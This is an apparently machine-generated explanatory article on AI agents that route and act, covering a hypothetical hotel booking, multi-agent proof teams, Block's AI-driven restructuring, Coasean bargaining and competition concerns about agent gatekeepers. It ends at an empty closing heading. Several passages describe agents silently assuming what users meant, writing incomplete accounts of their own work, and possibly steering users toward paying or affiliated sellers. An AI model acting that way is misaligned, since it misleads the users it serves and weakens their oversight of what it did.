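# AI agents that route and act: concentration of power, fragility and weak oversight

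## What it means for AI agents to route and act

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan a series of steps and carry them out with tools, without a person approving each step. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to respond to instructions in ordinary language. The tools are other programs the model can use, such as a web browser, a database or a payment service. In 2026 people use agents to buy laptops, write software and produce mathematical proofs.

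Software that acts by itself is much older than AI agents. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) compares agents with the advertising systems and trading bots that have long worked online. A trading bot's designers fixed its objective and permitted moves in advance, so an observer could mostly list beforehand what it might do and how it might fail. An agent is given a goal and works out the steps as it runs, changing the plan when a search returns nothing or a page won't load. Many products sold as agents are closer to trading bots because they put each request through a sequence of steps that a programmer set. The AI company Anthropic calls this a workflow, and Tang and Saadé adopt its distinction between workflows and agents. When a workflow sends a request the wrong way, someone can find the line of code responsible, but there may be no such line when an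 agent does the same.

Most of the argument about AI agents and power concerns how they route and act. Routing means deciding where information, a task, an order or a payment goes next, and which options are considered at all. Acting means taking a step that changes something outside the model, such as making a payment or a trade, changing code, or refusing a request. A refusal counts because someone goes without a refund or a loan as a result. Agents both route and act, whereas a search engine only routes and a standing order at a bank only makes payments.

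### Recommending and acting

*AI Agents and the Progressive Intermediation Between Users and Online Services* (Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues, 2026) reviews how software came to stand between people and the online services they use, and sorts current AI products by how much each can do. A chatbot answers from what the model learned in training. An answer engine, such as the AI summaries in Google's search results, also looks things up on the live web. A task-executing agent can do both and also act on other companies' services for the user, by booking, buying or submitting a form.

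All of these agents can route, but only the task-executing agent acts. A chatbot that names three hotels, for example, routes the user by leaving out the rest. The difference matters because a bad recommendation does no harm until the user follows it, whereas an agent that makes a bad purchase has already made it by the time the user finds out.

Current products sit at various points between the two. In August 2026, Google's AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, began completing hotel bookings in the United States with ten partners (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Mode completes hotel bookings with 10 partners in US rollout*). The user still picks the room and pays with Google Pay (Sood, 2026, *Google is turning AI Mode into an all-in-one travel agent*). By November, a button in ordinary hotel search results led to the same booking process (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Hotel Search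 Listings With Continue On Google*). OpenAI's Wallet, announced that month, goes further and lets an agent pay by itself within limits the user sets.

### One request, followed through

Suppose a traveller types "book a hotel under 150 euros", adds a city and a date, and leaves the rest to an agent. The city has 400 hotels. (The numbers are invented, and the agent is a general type, more independent than Google's.)

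The agent has to interpret the traveller's request, which leaves out details it needs, such as whether 150 euros is the price per night or for the whole stay, whether that includes the city tax, and whether the booking must be refundable. The agent can ask or assume, and which it tends to do depends on how the developer trained and instructed it. If it assumes, the traveller may never find out. Agents are often poor at this step. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that when Visa had 22 agents shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, only 57% of the shopping trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misread what the shopper wanted or did not ask obvious questions, such as whether the television had to work with games.

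Next, an agent or program called an orchestrator splits the goal into tasks and assigns them to other agents. One searches for rooms, another reads reviews, and a third handles payment. The developer may have fixed this division, or the model may improvise it. The traveller sees at most a progress line, so they can't tell from the screen if no agent was assigned to check whether the hotel's own website is cheaper.

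Then the agent chooses its sources. Suppose it can query two booking services that together list 250 of the 400 hotels. The other 150 are excluded before the agent compares any prices. Contracts between the agent's provider and the booking services partly determine which hotels the agent can find, as do technical factors. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a set of shopping figures from a company that screens online orders for fraud, includes advice that shops need prices and stock in a form software can parse, because agents pick from what they can read. A family-run hotel with its rates in a scanned PDF doesn't meet that requirement, however good its rooms are.

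The traveller named the limit used for filtering, but somebody else decides what it applies to. A room at 148 euros with a city tax of 4 euros passes if the booking service lists prices before tax and fails if it lists them after tax. The agent also rejects a room at 151 euros with breakfast, which the traveller might well have preferred. Filtering leaves sixty hotels.

The traveller gave no rule for ranking the sixty. The order comes from the developer's training, from the order in which the booking services returned their results, and possibly from payments by sellers. Rondina and colleagues raise the possibility, without measuring it, that an agent could steer people towards sellers who pay the model's owner, much as search engines do with advertisements but less visibly. Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) notes that software that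 does the browsing is less susceptible to adverts designed for humans. Influence over the ranking therefore moves from those who buy banner adverts to those who shape the agent. The developer may be unable to explain a particular ranking, since the same input to one of these models does not always lead to the same output, as the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI observed in an October 2025 essay.

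The agent acts, in the strict sense, when it pays. It can use a protocol, an agreed technical format through which the shop gives it access to checkout, or it can fill in the forms on the shop's web pages as a person would. In the week of November 23, 2026, 80% of the agent orders that Forter counted went through ordinary shop pages. The traveller set the spending limit, the card company wrote the rules on disputes, and the hotel wrote the cancellation terms. The agent accepted the hotel's terms for the traveller, probably without showing them to the traveller first.

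Finally, the agent reports that it has confirmed a booking at one hotel for 142 euros. The agent writes this account of its own work, and its developer shaped how much the account includes. It does not mention the 399 other hotels or why the agent did not choose them. The traveller set a price limit and perhaps a spending cap, and rules written by other people determined everything else. Tang and Saadé conclude that responsibility therefore no longer depends on a single click or moment of authorisation.

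### Why routing is power even when a person chooses

If the agent instead stops before paying and shows three hotels, the traveller has a real choice and can still reject a bad hotel. But the agent has already excluded the other 397, including any the traveller might have preferred. Whoever sets the rules for the shortlist therefore affects where the money goes, without forbidding anything or making the traveller feel pressured.

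Like software, a company's hierarchy routes information, and the assistant who decides which memos reach the director has more influence than the job title suggests. Travel sites and search engines have ranked hotels for decades, so a sceptic can fairly ask what AI agents add.

Rondina and colleagues partly agree. They find only a difference of degree in who governs the intermediary, since a private company sets the rules for an agent much as one did for earlier platforms. But they regard it as new that the intermediary now makes the final selection. A search engine returns a list that the user has to pick from, whereas an agent returns a finished answer or transaction, and the user doesn't need to choose among any links that show where it came from.

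Nothing stops the traveller from opening the links or asking for ten more hotels, but that takes time, and saving time was the reason for using an agent. The review doesn't establish how often people check, because it deliberately looks for harms and takes most of its evidence from chatbots and answer engines. It makes a good case that the position between user and service gives power to whoever holds it, but doesn't show how much of that power anyone has used.

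The power does not have to end up with the agent's developer either. If a traveller can tell the agent "nearest the station, no chains, ignore sponsored results" and the agent complies, the traveller controls the ranking instead of the booking site.

### One agent and many

Leverage is how much one person or organisation can bring about through the agents they direct. A single agent can save its user an afternoon of work, but someone directing a thousand agents can attempt things they couldn't with one.

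Who holds that leverage depends partly on how the agents are organised. Rondina and colleagues describe centralised teams, in which one agent plans and the rest execute, hierarchical teams, in which decisions pass down a tree, and teams of peers. They stress that the choice determines where decisions get made. The evidence so far favours putting one agent in charge. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when each can treat the others as tools that take a defined request and return a defined result, but struggle when they have to deal with one another as long-lived equals. If that holds, builders have a practical reason to use an orchestrator, which lets whoever instructs it direct the whole team.

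The clearest example comes from mathematics. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 129 pages, and mathematicians had worked for years towards a version that a computer could check line by line. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) presented one. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, directed dozens of agents for 11 days, and they wrote 13 million lines of proof code and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

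Two months later the company repeated the exercise without the researcher. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a team of 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers. The staff told the lead to split the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to expect work from the lead. The team finished in 28.7 hours, with a proof one-seventh as long as the first. The staff had given it a head start by supplying a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the September run. Mathematics also suits this way of working unusually well, because a computer can check every step of a proof, so nobody has to trust the 999 helpers. No comparable checker exists for decisions such as whom to hire or which hotel to book.

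### The scale in late 2026

The usual measure of what an agent can do alone is the length of the tasks it can complete. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives them tasks that skilled people have also done and rates each task by how long the people took. On METR's original chart, the length of task that the leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the chart in November with tasks that take people far longer, and found some abilities still growing exponentially. The chart measures human working time, which is a poor guide to how long the agent runs. Much of the progress has come in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers,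 while work that calls for judgment lags behind. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports.

Consumers use AI for recommendations far more than they let it act for them. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) shows that visits to American shopping sites from AI links rose 91% in a year. Those visits were 72% more likely than others to end in a purchase, compared with 17% the year before. This is weak evidence that AI persuades people to buy, because someone who clicks through after asking an assistant questions may have mostly decided already. It is better evidence that assistants route shoppers, since these shoppers reached the shop through the assistant's link.

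Few shoppers let AI agents place their orders. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) puts agents' share at about one order in 6,150, although over half of shoppers had used AI to choose. *美国黑五消费* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a Chinese business site about the same weekend, puts it much higher, at 0.4% of online orders, or one in 250, and 0.2% of their value. Those two shares seem inconsistent, because the article also has agents' orders averaging more than twice the size of ordinary ones, which would make their share of value larger than their share of orders. Both sources put agents' share of orders well under 1%, but the number of agent orders is growing fast. Forter counted 197 times as many over the long Black Friday weekend as in the 2025 peak season.

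Lack of trust seems to be part of what holds people back. Wahba cites a finding that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle a transaction. Expedia's chief executive, Ariane Gorin, said in November that agents had not yet changed customers' booking decisions, according to EconoTimes' *Expedia CEO Says AI Agents Have Yet to Change Booking Habits* (2026). Most travellers do not yet use an agent that handles an entire hotel booking, though some developers and researchers already work with large teams of agents.

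### Four claims in dispute

Critics of this development make four main claims, all of them contested. The first is that agents create gatekeepers, because the firm that supplies an agent can decide which shops and services its users reach. The second is that agents free leaders from needing other people's cooperation, since someone who directs a thousand agents does not have to persuade a thousand employees, any of whom might refuse. The third is that agents fail together, because many run on the same or similar models and react to one another's actions. The fourth is that agents are poorly supervised, because the people who are supposed to check them cannot keep up with their speed and numbers.

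## The case that agents spread power and improve coordination

Optimists argue that routing information and decisions through people is slow. In a large organisation, news goes up to someone with the authority to decide, the decision comes back down, and everyone on the way adds delay. If software passed these messages along, people lower down could act on what they know without waiting. People in different organisations could also make deals that now take more effort than they are worth.

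### Hierarchy as a way to route information

In *From Hierarchy to Intelligence* (March 2026), Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, and Roelof Botha, of the investment firm Sequoia, apply this argument to companies. They argue that hierarchy exists because one leader can manage only about three to eight people. The Roman army therefore put eight soldiers under one leader, ten such groups under a centurion, and so on up to a legion of about 5,000. American railways borrowed the structure from the military in the nineteenth century, and other companies copied the railways.

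If each manager can oversee five people, a company with 6,000 front-line workers needs about 1,500 managers in six layers: 1,200 for the workers, 240 to manage those managers, then 48, 10, 2 and a chief executive. If each could oversee fifty, the company would need 124 managers in three layers. (The number of layers is roughly the logarithm of the headcount divided by the logarithm of the span, rounded up.) Each layer a message passes through adds a person who can delay or garble it.

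The limit is less strict than the essay suggests. A centurion with ten groups had more than eight subordinates. Munis (2026), in *Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha think AI can make middle management obsolete*, reports that Meta's AI team has fifty employees per manager. Still, companies that tried to do without hierarchy mostly came back to it. Spotify returned to conventional management as it grew, and the games company Valve struggled to extend its flat structure beyond a few hundred people. Dorsey and Botha think these companies lacked a technology that could do the coordinating, and that AI can do it.

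### What Block is building

Block intends to use AI to do the work of its management hierarchy, whereas most companies give each employee an AI assistant and leave the hierarchy unchanged. Block's staff work remotely, so their decisions, code, plans and discussions are already recorded. AI uses these records to maintain a "company world model", which tracks what people are building, what is stuck and where resources are going. A second model covers customers. Block sees the buyer's side of many payments through Cash App and the seller's side through Square, and it uses both to build a financial picture of each person and business.

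Dorsey and Botha break the products down into "capabilities", which are basic services such as payments, lending and payroll. An "intelligence layer" combines them into offers. In their example, a restaurant's cash is running low ahead of a seasonal dip that the customer model has detected before. The intelligence layer puts together a short-term loan, fits the repayments to the restaurant's income and offers it to the owner before they have thought of borrowing. No product manager decided to build that offer. When the layer needs a capability that Block lacks, the missing capability goes on the list of things to build next.

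People keep three roles, and permanent middle managers disappear. Individual contributors build and run the parts of the system. Directly responsible individuals take charge of a problem such as merchants leaving, perhaps for 90 days, and have the authority to pull in people from other teams. Player-coaches do technical work and also develop their colleagues.

This would spread power in one sense, because an engineer who can see what the whole company is doing needs less permission. Dorsey and Botha leave strategy and priorities to the directly responsible individuals, but they don't say who appoints those individuals. Whoever does would gain much of the influence that the managers lose.

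### What has happened at Block since

Block cut its staff before Dorsey published the theory. On February 26, 2026, he announced that the company would shrink from more than 10,000 people to fewer than 6,000, and its shares rose more than 20% before trading opened the next day (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block*). He attributed the cuts to AI tools that let smaller, flatter teams do more. eWeek's *More Tech Layoffs* reports that he also admitted to a critic that Block had hired too many people during the pandemic. Reversing that would have saved money even without AI.

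Block's adjusted operating income was $923 million in the third quarter of 2026, up from $480 million a year earlier (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026, *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*). Gross profit rose 22%. Spending on product development fell 11%, according to a Taiwanese business report (商傳媒, 2026, *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市*). Dorsey says that Block now develops and ships products faster and that other businesses can do the same (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*).

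The new structure probably explains little of this. Gross profit had already grown 24% in the last quarter before the cuts. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the jump in operating income almost entirely to Cash App's lending business, where new consumer loans grew 40% to $19 billion. Block's losses on loans and other money owed to it grew faster, by 65.6%.

That attribution probably understates how much of the increase came from the job cuts. Block expects the cuts to save $800 million to $900 million a year, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*. Spread evenly, that is $200 million to $225 million a quarter, or about half of the increase. These savings don't show that AI has taken over the work, because a company saves a salary even if nobody does the work, at least until the undone work starts to affect results. Dorsey's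 target of over $2 million in gross profit per employee doesn't show it either, because cutting staff raises that figure by itself. On Block's forecast for 2026, gross profit would be about $2.1 million each for 6,000 people, compared with about $1.3 million each for the old 10,000.

On November 4 Block told more employees that it was eliminating their jobs, but did not disclose how many. Dorsey had written in February that repeated rounds of cuts destroy morale and trust. The internal notice, which Business Insider saw and Baller Alert relayed, mentioned better tools for routine tasks but did not mention AI. The theory predicts that information reaches people sooner and that they decide better as a result, but none of these figures measures either effect.

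Block has also opened its tools to others. In July it released Buzz, an open-source workspace that agents join as members. Buzz logs each agent's actions under that agent's own identity (PYMNTS, *Dorsey’s Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees*, 2026). In November Block launched Builderlab, a business platform built on Buzz, and promoted the agents there as named, auditable teammates (Faye, *Block Builderlab Launch Event 2026*, 2026). If a firm of twenty people can run the same software, the gains needn't stay with Block. But Dorsey has a product to sell, so his account of how well it works deserves some caution.

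### Deals that cost too much to make

The broader version of the optimists' case comes from economics. In 1937 Ronald Coase asked why companies exist when people could buy what they need from one another. He answered that using a market has costs, because somebody has to learn the prices, negotiate, write the contract and check that the other side keeps to it. Economists call these transaction costs. In a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) asserts that AI is collapsing them.

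Suppose a café would earn 50 euros more on a Thursday by having a band play in its courtyard. A neighbour has the legal right to quiet and would put up with the noise for 30 euros. Any price between 30 and 50 euros leaves both better off, so the deal is worth 20 euros. But each has to find out what the other wants, and they have to agree on a price and make sure the band stops at eleven. If that takes 30 euros' worth of time and fees, the deal would lose 10 euros, so the band doesn't play. If two AI agents can arrange it for 1 euro, the café and the neighbour have 19 euros left to share.

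If the café has the right to make noise instead, the neighbour would have to offer at least 50 euros for an evening of quiet worth 30, so the band still plays. When bargaining is nearly free, the band plays whoever holds the right, which is the core of what economists call the Coase theorem. When bargaining costs 30 euros, the band plays only if the café already has the right to make noise. Cheap bargaining therefore makes the starting rights matter less for what happens, but they still determine who pays. The neighbour receives at least 30 euros for accepting the noise if they have the right to quiet, and nothing otherwise.

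In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect agents to catch on first in markets where people already hire intermediaries, such as housing. A family may buy a home once in ten years, from people who deal in homes every day, and an agent that draws on millions of past sales could narrow that gap in knowledge. Agents can also negotiate with many landlords at once and start more than a year ahead. And they could stop firms profiting from customers' mistakes, such as choosing a phone contract that doesn't suit how they use the phone. This is the best argument that agents spread power, because until now only wealthy people and companies have had patient, expert negotiators.

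Agents could also make it practical to match people in better ways. In a method called deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, every job applicant first applies to their favourite employer. Each employer provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best, up to the number of jobs it has, and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants apply to their next choice, and an employer can replace someone it was keeping with a better applicant. When no rejected applicant has anywhere left to apply, no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to their own matches. The method requires everyone to rank their options, which is tedious when there are 3,000 employers. An agent could draft the ranking from a paragraph about what the person wants.

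Shahidi and colleagues leave the overall effect open. If applying for a job takes no effort, people will apply for many more jobs, and employers will find it harder to pick out the serious candidates because they can no longer judge interest by the effort put into a letter. Firms may also respond to better comparison shopping by making their prices harder to compare. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely did not.

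### Bargaining among thousands

Seb Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind and wrote *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* in a personal capacity. Krier imagines everyone having a personal agent that knows their preferences and negotiates for them all day. A delivery company's agent planning a route down a street where a child has asthma would see a higher price for driving there, and would either pay the residents a "clean air fee" or send the truck another way. If a neighbour in labour needed to reach the hospital, everyone's agents could drop the price to clear the road.

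His most interesting claim is that agents can let scattered people organise, as large companies always could. Suppose a factory would gain 200,000 euros by polluting more, while 10,000 residents would each suffer 30 euros' worth of harm, or 300,000 euros in all. Each resident has a right to object, but objecting takes 50 euros' worth of time, so nobody does and the factory goes ahead. If an agent can object for a few cents, the residents can act together and ask for 300,000 euros, which the factory won't pay because it exceeds what the factory would gain.

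Easier negotiation doesn't remove every obstacle. When a developer needs every homeowner's consent, one of them can hold out for a much higher price. Krier suggests that the owners form a club. Each privately enters the lowest price they would accept, the software makes the developer a single offer, and all the owners receive the same amount. He argues that owners then gain nothing by exaggerating, but the owner with the highest minimum can still gain by it. Suppose three owners would accept 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 euros, and the developer would pay up to 120,000 in total. A common price that satisfies all three must be at least 30,000 each. If the third owner claims to need 40,000, the developer still pays and every owner gets 10,000 more. If that owner claims 41,000, the deal fails even though the developer would have paid enough to satisfy everyone. Faster software doesn't help, because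 that owner still has a reason to hide their true minimum. Krier also proposes taxing owners on the price they claim, which would help, but someone needs the authority to collect the tax.

Krier acknowledges that unequal wealth is a harder problem. A poor farmer may sell the right to clean air cheaply because they need cash this month. He proposes that governments or charities pay for basic agents for people who cannot afford them, and that communities settle some questions by equal votes instead of bids. His proposal still depends heavily on working government, because democratic politics would decide who starts with which rights, courts would enforce the contracts, and the state would forbid acts that no payment could make acceptable, such as releasing a pathogen.

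It also depends on agents being loyal to their users. Krier expects competition to provide loyal agents, because people can leave a bad one very easily. But they first have to notice that it is bad. MIT IDE's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets* describes a user who is happy with the price an agent found but cannot tell whether it was the best offer or whether the agent had a reason to promote sponsored products. The traveller in the hotel example was in the same position. Much therefore depends on whether users or platforms control the agents.

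### Cheaper coordination can favour either size

Coase's theory also explains how large companies get, but it supports the optimists less than they might hope. If the work itself costs the same either way, a company keeps a job inside when managing it costs less than contracting it out. Suppose managing a job costs 20 euros and contracting it out costs 30, so the company keeps it. If agents cut the cost of contracting to 3 euros and the cost of managing to 10, the job goes to an outside supplier, perhaps a one-person firm. If they cut contracting to 3 and managing to 2, the job stays inside. Much cheaper coordination therefore moves work to small firms only if contracting becomes cheaper than managing the work inside.

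arcove, in *Cores and Seams*, makes this point directly. AI lets someone working alone do what a whole procurement department does, and it also works as a middle manager that a large organisation can multiply without limit. The theory doesn't settle which cost will fall further. Block is working on the cost of managing, while Krier has the cost of contracting in mind. There is some reason to expect managing to get cheaper sooner. A company can give all its agents the same records and the same boss, whereas agents from different firms have to establish whom they are dealing with and what the other side is hiding. Anthropic's finding that agents work better as one another's tools than as long-lived equals points the same way.

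Even when work moves to smaller firms, power may not move with it. The newsletter publisher Blockworks recounts that the internet made it cheaper to find suppliers and send them contracts, and that companies such as Apple, Dell and Nike used it to coordinate suppliers around the world. Many more firms took part in making a laptop or a shoe, but the brand still decided what they made.

Headcount is also becoming a poor guide to how concentrated an economy is. arcove raises the possibility of a "large firm" with one employee or none. An economy with millions of tiny companies might look decentralised even if a few of them direct most of the activity.

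### AI as a normal technology

Other sceptics of the alarm about AI expect smaller and slower change. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI resembles electricity or the internet, and may transform the economy at a pace that institutions can absorb. They separate progress in the models from the building of useful products, and both from the slower process of people adopting those products and changing how they work. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because replacing a steam engine with one achieved little until the owners rearranged the factory around it.

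They also expect people to keep control. As AI does more of the work, they argue, more jobs will consist of specifying, monitoring and checking what it does, and companies have commercial reasons to avoid systems they can't rely on. They oppose keeping powerful AI in a few trusted hands, because that would weaken competition and leave society exposed if one of those few failed. They would rather build up defences across many institutions.

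Events since then support part of this argument. Capability has run ahead of adoption, much as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. Leading models can complete much longer tasks than they could a year ago, but shoppers still let agents place very few of their orders. However, the number of orders agents place is growing so fast that their share may not stay small for long.

Block is a difficult case for Narayanan and Kapoor. In their terms, giving every employee an assistant is like putting an electric motor in an old factory, whereas Block is trying to rearrange the factory. They would predict years of trouble, and Dorsey and Botha write that parts of the plan "will likely break before they work". But Block cut jobs with a single announcement. Institutions such as courts and regulators may adapt over decades, but a chief executive can reorganise a company much faster, before anyone knows whether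 the new arrangement works. If many do so at once, slow adoption would protect people less than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

### What managers do besides routing

Dorsey's critics mainly reply that managers also judge, object and take responsibility. His own historical examples support them. The Prussian reformers whom Dorsey and Botha credit with inventing middle management wanted staff officers who could supply the talents that incompetent generals lacked, which required judgment. Each Roman unit had a named commander with defined authority, so everyone knew whom to blame. In *Intelligence Over Hierarchy*, Torniai praises Dorsey and Botha's essay as the most serious rethinking of corporate structure in years, but describes its target more cautiously as hierarchy "or at least the information-routing function".

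In the restaurant loan example, a manager who knew that the owner was ill and thinking of closing would not have offered the loan, but illness may not show up in payment data. Dorsey and Botha accept that people should make the ethical, novel and high-stakes decisions. But in their example nobody looks at the loan until the owner has already seen it, so the model would have to flag the cases that people should decide.

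Managers can also check leaders' power by refusing orders. One told to push loans on struggling restaurants can argue, stall or resign. The optimists can answer that managers block good ideas at least as often as bad ones. Munis reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, complained of middle managers who "want to put their fingerprint on everything". If front-line staff could see the whole company's plans, more people might be able to object, but they may be reluctant to do so in a company that has just dismissed 40% of its workforce.

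Block's design assigns responsibility to the directly responsible individuals. But some of them may work on a problem for only 90 days, and a loan made on day 80 can go bad long after the person responsible for it has moved on.

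## The case that agents become gatekeepers to the economy

Krier expects competition to keep agents loyal, because people can leave a bad one. Critics think many people will find leaving harder than Krier suggests, and that sellers will have little choice but to deal with whichever agents their customers use. They expect a few firms to supply most of those agents and so become gatekeepers that others must go through to reach customers or services.

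In *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, written for the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, Colville (2026) argues that AI agents could become gatekeepers to the economy. Since the middle of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have released personal agents for consumers. Colville thinks each company wants its agent to replace dozens of apps and websites, so that people buy groceries, book holidays, read the news and deal with the government through it. A firm that succeeded could charge merchants high commissions, favour the sellers who pay it, and use what the agent knows about each person to help set the prices they are charged. Colville accepts that these risks are lower where users can easily switch agents.

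### Why a seller would pay

Suppose a hotel makes a profit of 30 euros on each night it sells, and an agent that brings it 100 one-night bookings starts to demand a commission. If the hotel refuses, the agent books those travellers into other hotels, except for some who want that hotel in particular and will book it another way. If 80 of the 100 would do so, refusing costs the hotel 20 bookings, or 600 euros in profit, so it would pay up to 6 euros a night to keep all 100. If only 10 would, refusing costs it 2,700 euros, and it would pay up to 27 euros a night. The most an agent can charge per sale is therefore the seller's profit on that sale multiplied by the share of the agent's customers that the seller would lose by refusing.

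This calculation doesn't depend on the agent's share of the whole market. An agent that handles one booking in a hundred could take most of the profit on that booking, though the hotel would hardly notice. A larger market share increases the total the agent collects and makes it harder for the hotel to survive without the agent.

Competition between agents may not protect hotels either. If every traveller uses only one agent, each agent is the only route to its travellers, even if there are ten agents. Economists call this a competitive bottleneck. The agents might compete by using the commissions to give travellers a cheaper service, but hotels would still pay those commissions and would probably raise their prices to cover them.

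### How an agent gets into that position

An agent has an advantage if it is already on people's phones or in the software they use at work. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Avis n° 26-A-05* (2026), an advisory opinion by France's competition authority, gives examples. Google can preinstall Gemini on Android, which more than seven in ten smartphone owners use. Microsoft can build Copilot into Word and Excel, and Meta offers its assistant inside WhatsApp, which has 3 billion users. Companies that own these products can favour their own agents, for instance by reserving the spoken command that wakes the phone. They can also make deals with other agents' suppliers for a place on the phone, but this helps little if few people notice the agent. OpenAI arranged for Apple to build ChatGPT into Siri in 2024, and the press later reported that OpenAI was disappointed by how little exposure Apple had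 given it.

A firm's other products make its agent more useful. An agent that can read the user's email and calendar can find out when a flight lands and book a hotel to match. Colville lists 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products around the two companies' assistants, including Google's own services for flights, hotels, shopping and payment. A rival can often connect to the same mailbox, but companies told the Autorité de la concurrence that outside agents tend to get narrower access than the built-in one. The agent could also promote the firm's other products. For example, Google's agent could send a traveller to Google's own hotel search when another site has a better offer, and the traveller would have trouble detecting this self-preference.

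Over time, an agent builds up a history of its user, including their shoe size, allergies and favourite seat on the train. The user also corrects its mistakes and gives it access to accounts. Someone who switches to another agent has to repeat much of this. If that takes five hours that the user values at 20 euros each, the old agent's worse deals can cost them up to 100 euros before switching is worthwhile. If the agent's supplier shared the history with a seller, it would also help the seller work out how much the user is willing to pay.

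Some firms have made switching agents easier. In March 2026 Anthropic promoted a tool that gives users a prompt asking their old agent what it knows about them, so they can copy the answer into Claude. Google later offered something similar for Gemini. The Autorité de la concurrence points out that the old agent's supplier could instruct the agent to refuse, and that the tools don't help people who want to keep using several agents at once.

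The supplier also controls the ranking. A page of search results usually shows ten links, whereas an agent typically presents a handful of offers. The supplier instructs the agent how many to show and in what form. Online sellers told the authority that they struggle to understand why an agent includes one shop and leaves out another. A place on such a short list is valuable, so the supplier could sell it. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026, charging 60 dollars per thousand views at first and 25 by April. It says the adverts don't influence the answers, which a separate system produces. Another supplier told the authority the same about adverts, but the authority received no equivalent assurance about commercial partnerships. Anthropic has said it will keep Claude free of adverts, and Perplexity dropped its own tests because it feared losing users'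 trust.

A biased ranking can have lasting effects when an agent handles repeat purchases. If the agent chose a detergent because its maker was a partner, and then reorders it every month without comparing prices, the partner keeps getting the sale. The agent doesn't consider a cheaper brand that comes out later.

The last source of control is the technical standards that let agents read a shop's catalogue, fill a basket and pay. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released one in September 2025. Shops must apply to take part and then regularly submit their product lists. Google released another in January 2026, which has each shop publish a file describing what it offers and how customers can pay. Both are open source, so anyone can read and reuse the code. But whoever decides the next version could add requirements that favour its own payment service, and collect a fee on each sale.

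That would only matter if shops used the standard. PPC Land, a trade publication on online marketing, reports that a scan of more than 3 million websites in May 2026 found Google's standard on 26. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe have joined the council that steers the standard. Their membership makes it harder for Google to impose terms alone, but a council of large companies might still neglect the interests of small shops.

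### Political influence

Agents can filter the news a voter sees just as they filter the hotels a traveller sees. Colville argues that firms could influence people through what their agents present, and could go further by threatening to withdraw services people depend on. A state with power over the firms could do the same.

On June 12, 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to block everyone who was not an American national from using two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lifted the restrictions a few weeks later. The order concerned the models themselves, and its aim was not to influence an election or a foreign policy, as far as the Autorité de la concurrence's account shows. But it shows that a government can close such a gateway to most of the world at short notice.

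There is much less evidence that suppliers slant the news. The French opinion deals with competition and doesn't examine slanting, but it does show why slanting would be hard to notice. In figures published in 2025, French news sites got less than 1% of their traffic from AI agents, compared with about 20% from Google's search and news services. This could mean that few people asked agents about the news at the time, or that people read the agent's answer and didn't open the article behind it.

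### What the French authority found

The Autorité de la concurrence opened its inquiry in January 2026, received about 40 contributions, and published its opinion on July 17. It did not accuse any company of breaking the law. According to the opinion's best-known figure, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the worldwide market for AI agents in May.

The 84% figure comes from the research firm Sensor Tower, via a French news article, and the opinion doesn't state whether it is a share of users, visits or revenue. The authority also uses "agent" broadly, to include assistants that only answer questions. When the opinion appeared, no agent available to the French public could complete a purchase by itself, so the figure probably mostly measures chatbot use. It shows which firms already have users they could offer a purchasing agent to, but not that those firms control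 any purchasing.

The finding that entry is easier than expansion rests on better evidence. A new firm can avoid the very large upfront investment of training a model by renting one from a cloud provider. Amazon's catalogue has more than 100 models and Google's more than 200. The firm can also use an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers that determine its behaviour so that others can run it on their own machines. Growing is harder, because the firm has to reach users who already have an agent on their phones, obtain good data, and pay to run the model every time someone uses it. The opinion cites an estimate that a complex task carried out by an agent cost 1.20 dollars on average in 2026, whereas a single answer cost 4 cents in 2023. The gap shows why a free agent that carries out tasks is much more expensive to offer than a free chatbot, but it isn't evidence of a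 thirtyfold rise in prices, because the two figures cover different kinds of work.

Agents sent online shops in France less than 5% of their traffic, but this could reach 20% to 25% by 2030, according to *AI agents*, the Autorité de la concurrence's English summary of its opinion. The full opinion attributes the upper figure to forecasts by some of the companies that answered the authority's consultation. The companies disagreed about whether buying through agents would add a sales channel or replace existing ones.

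### What ChatGPT and Gemini read before they recommend

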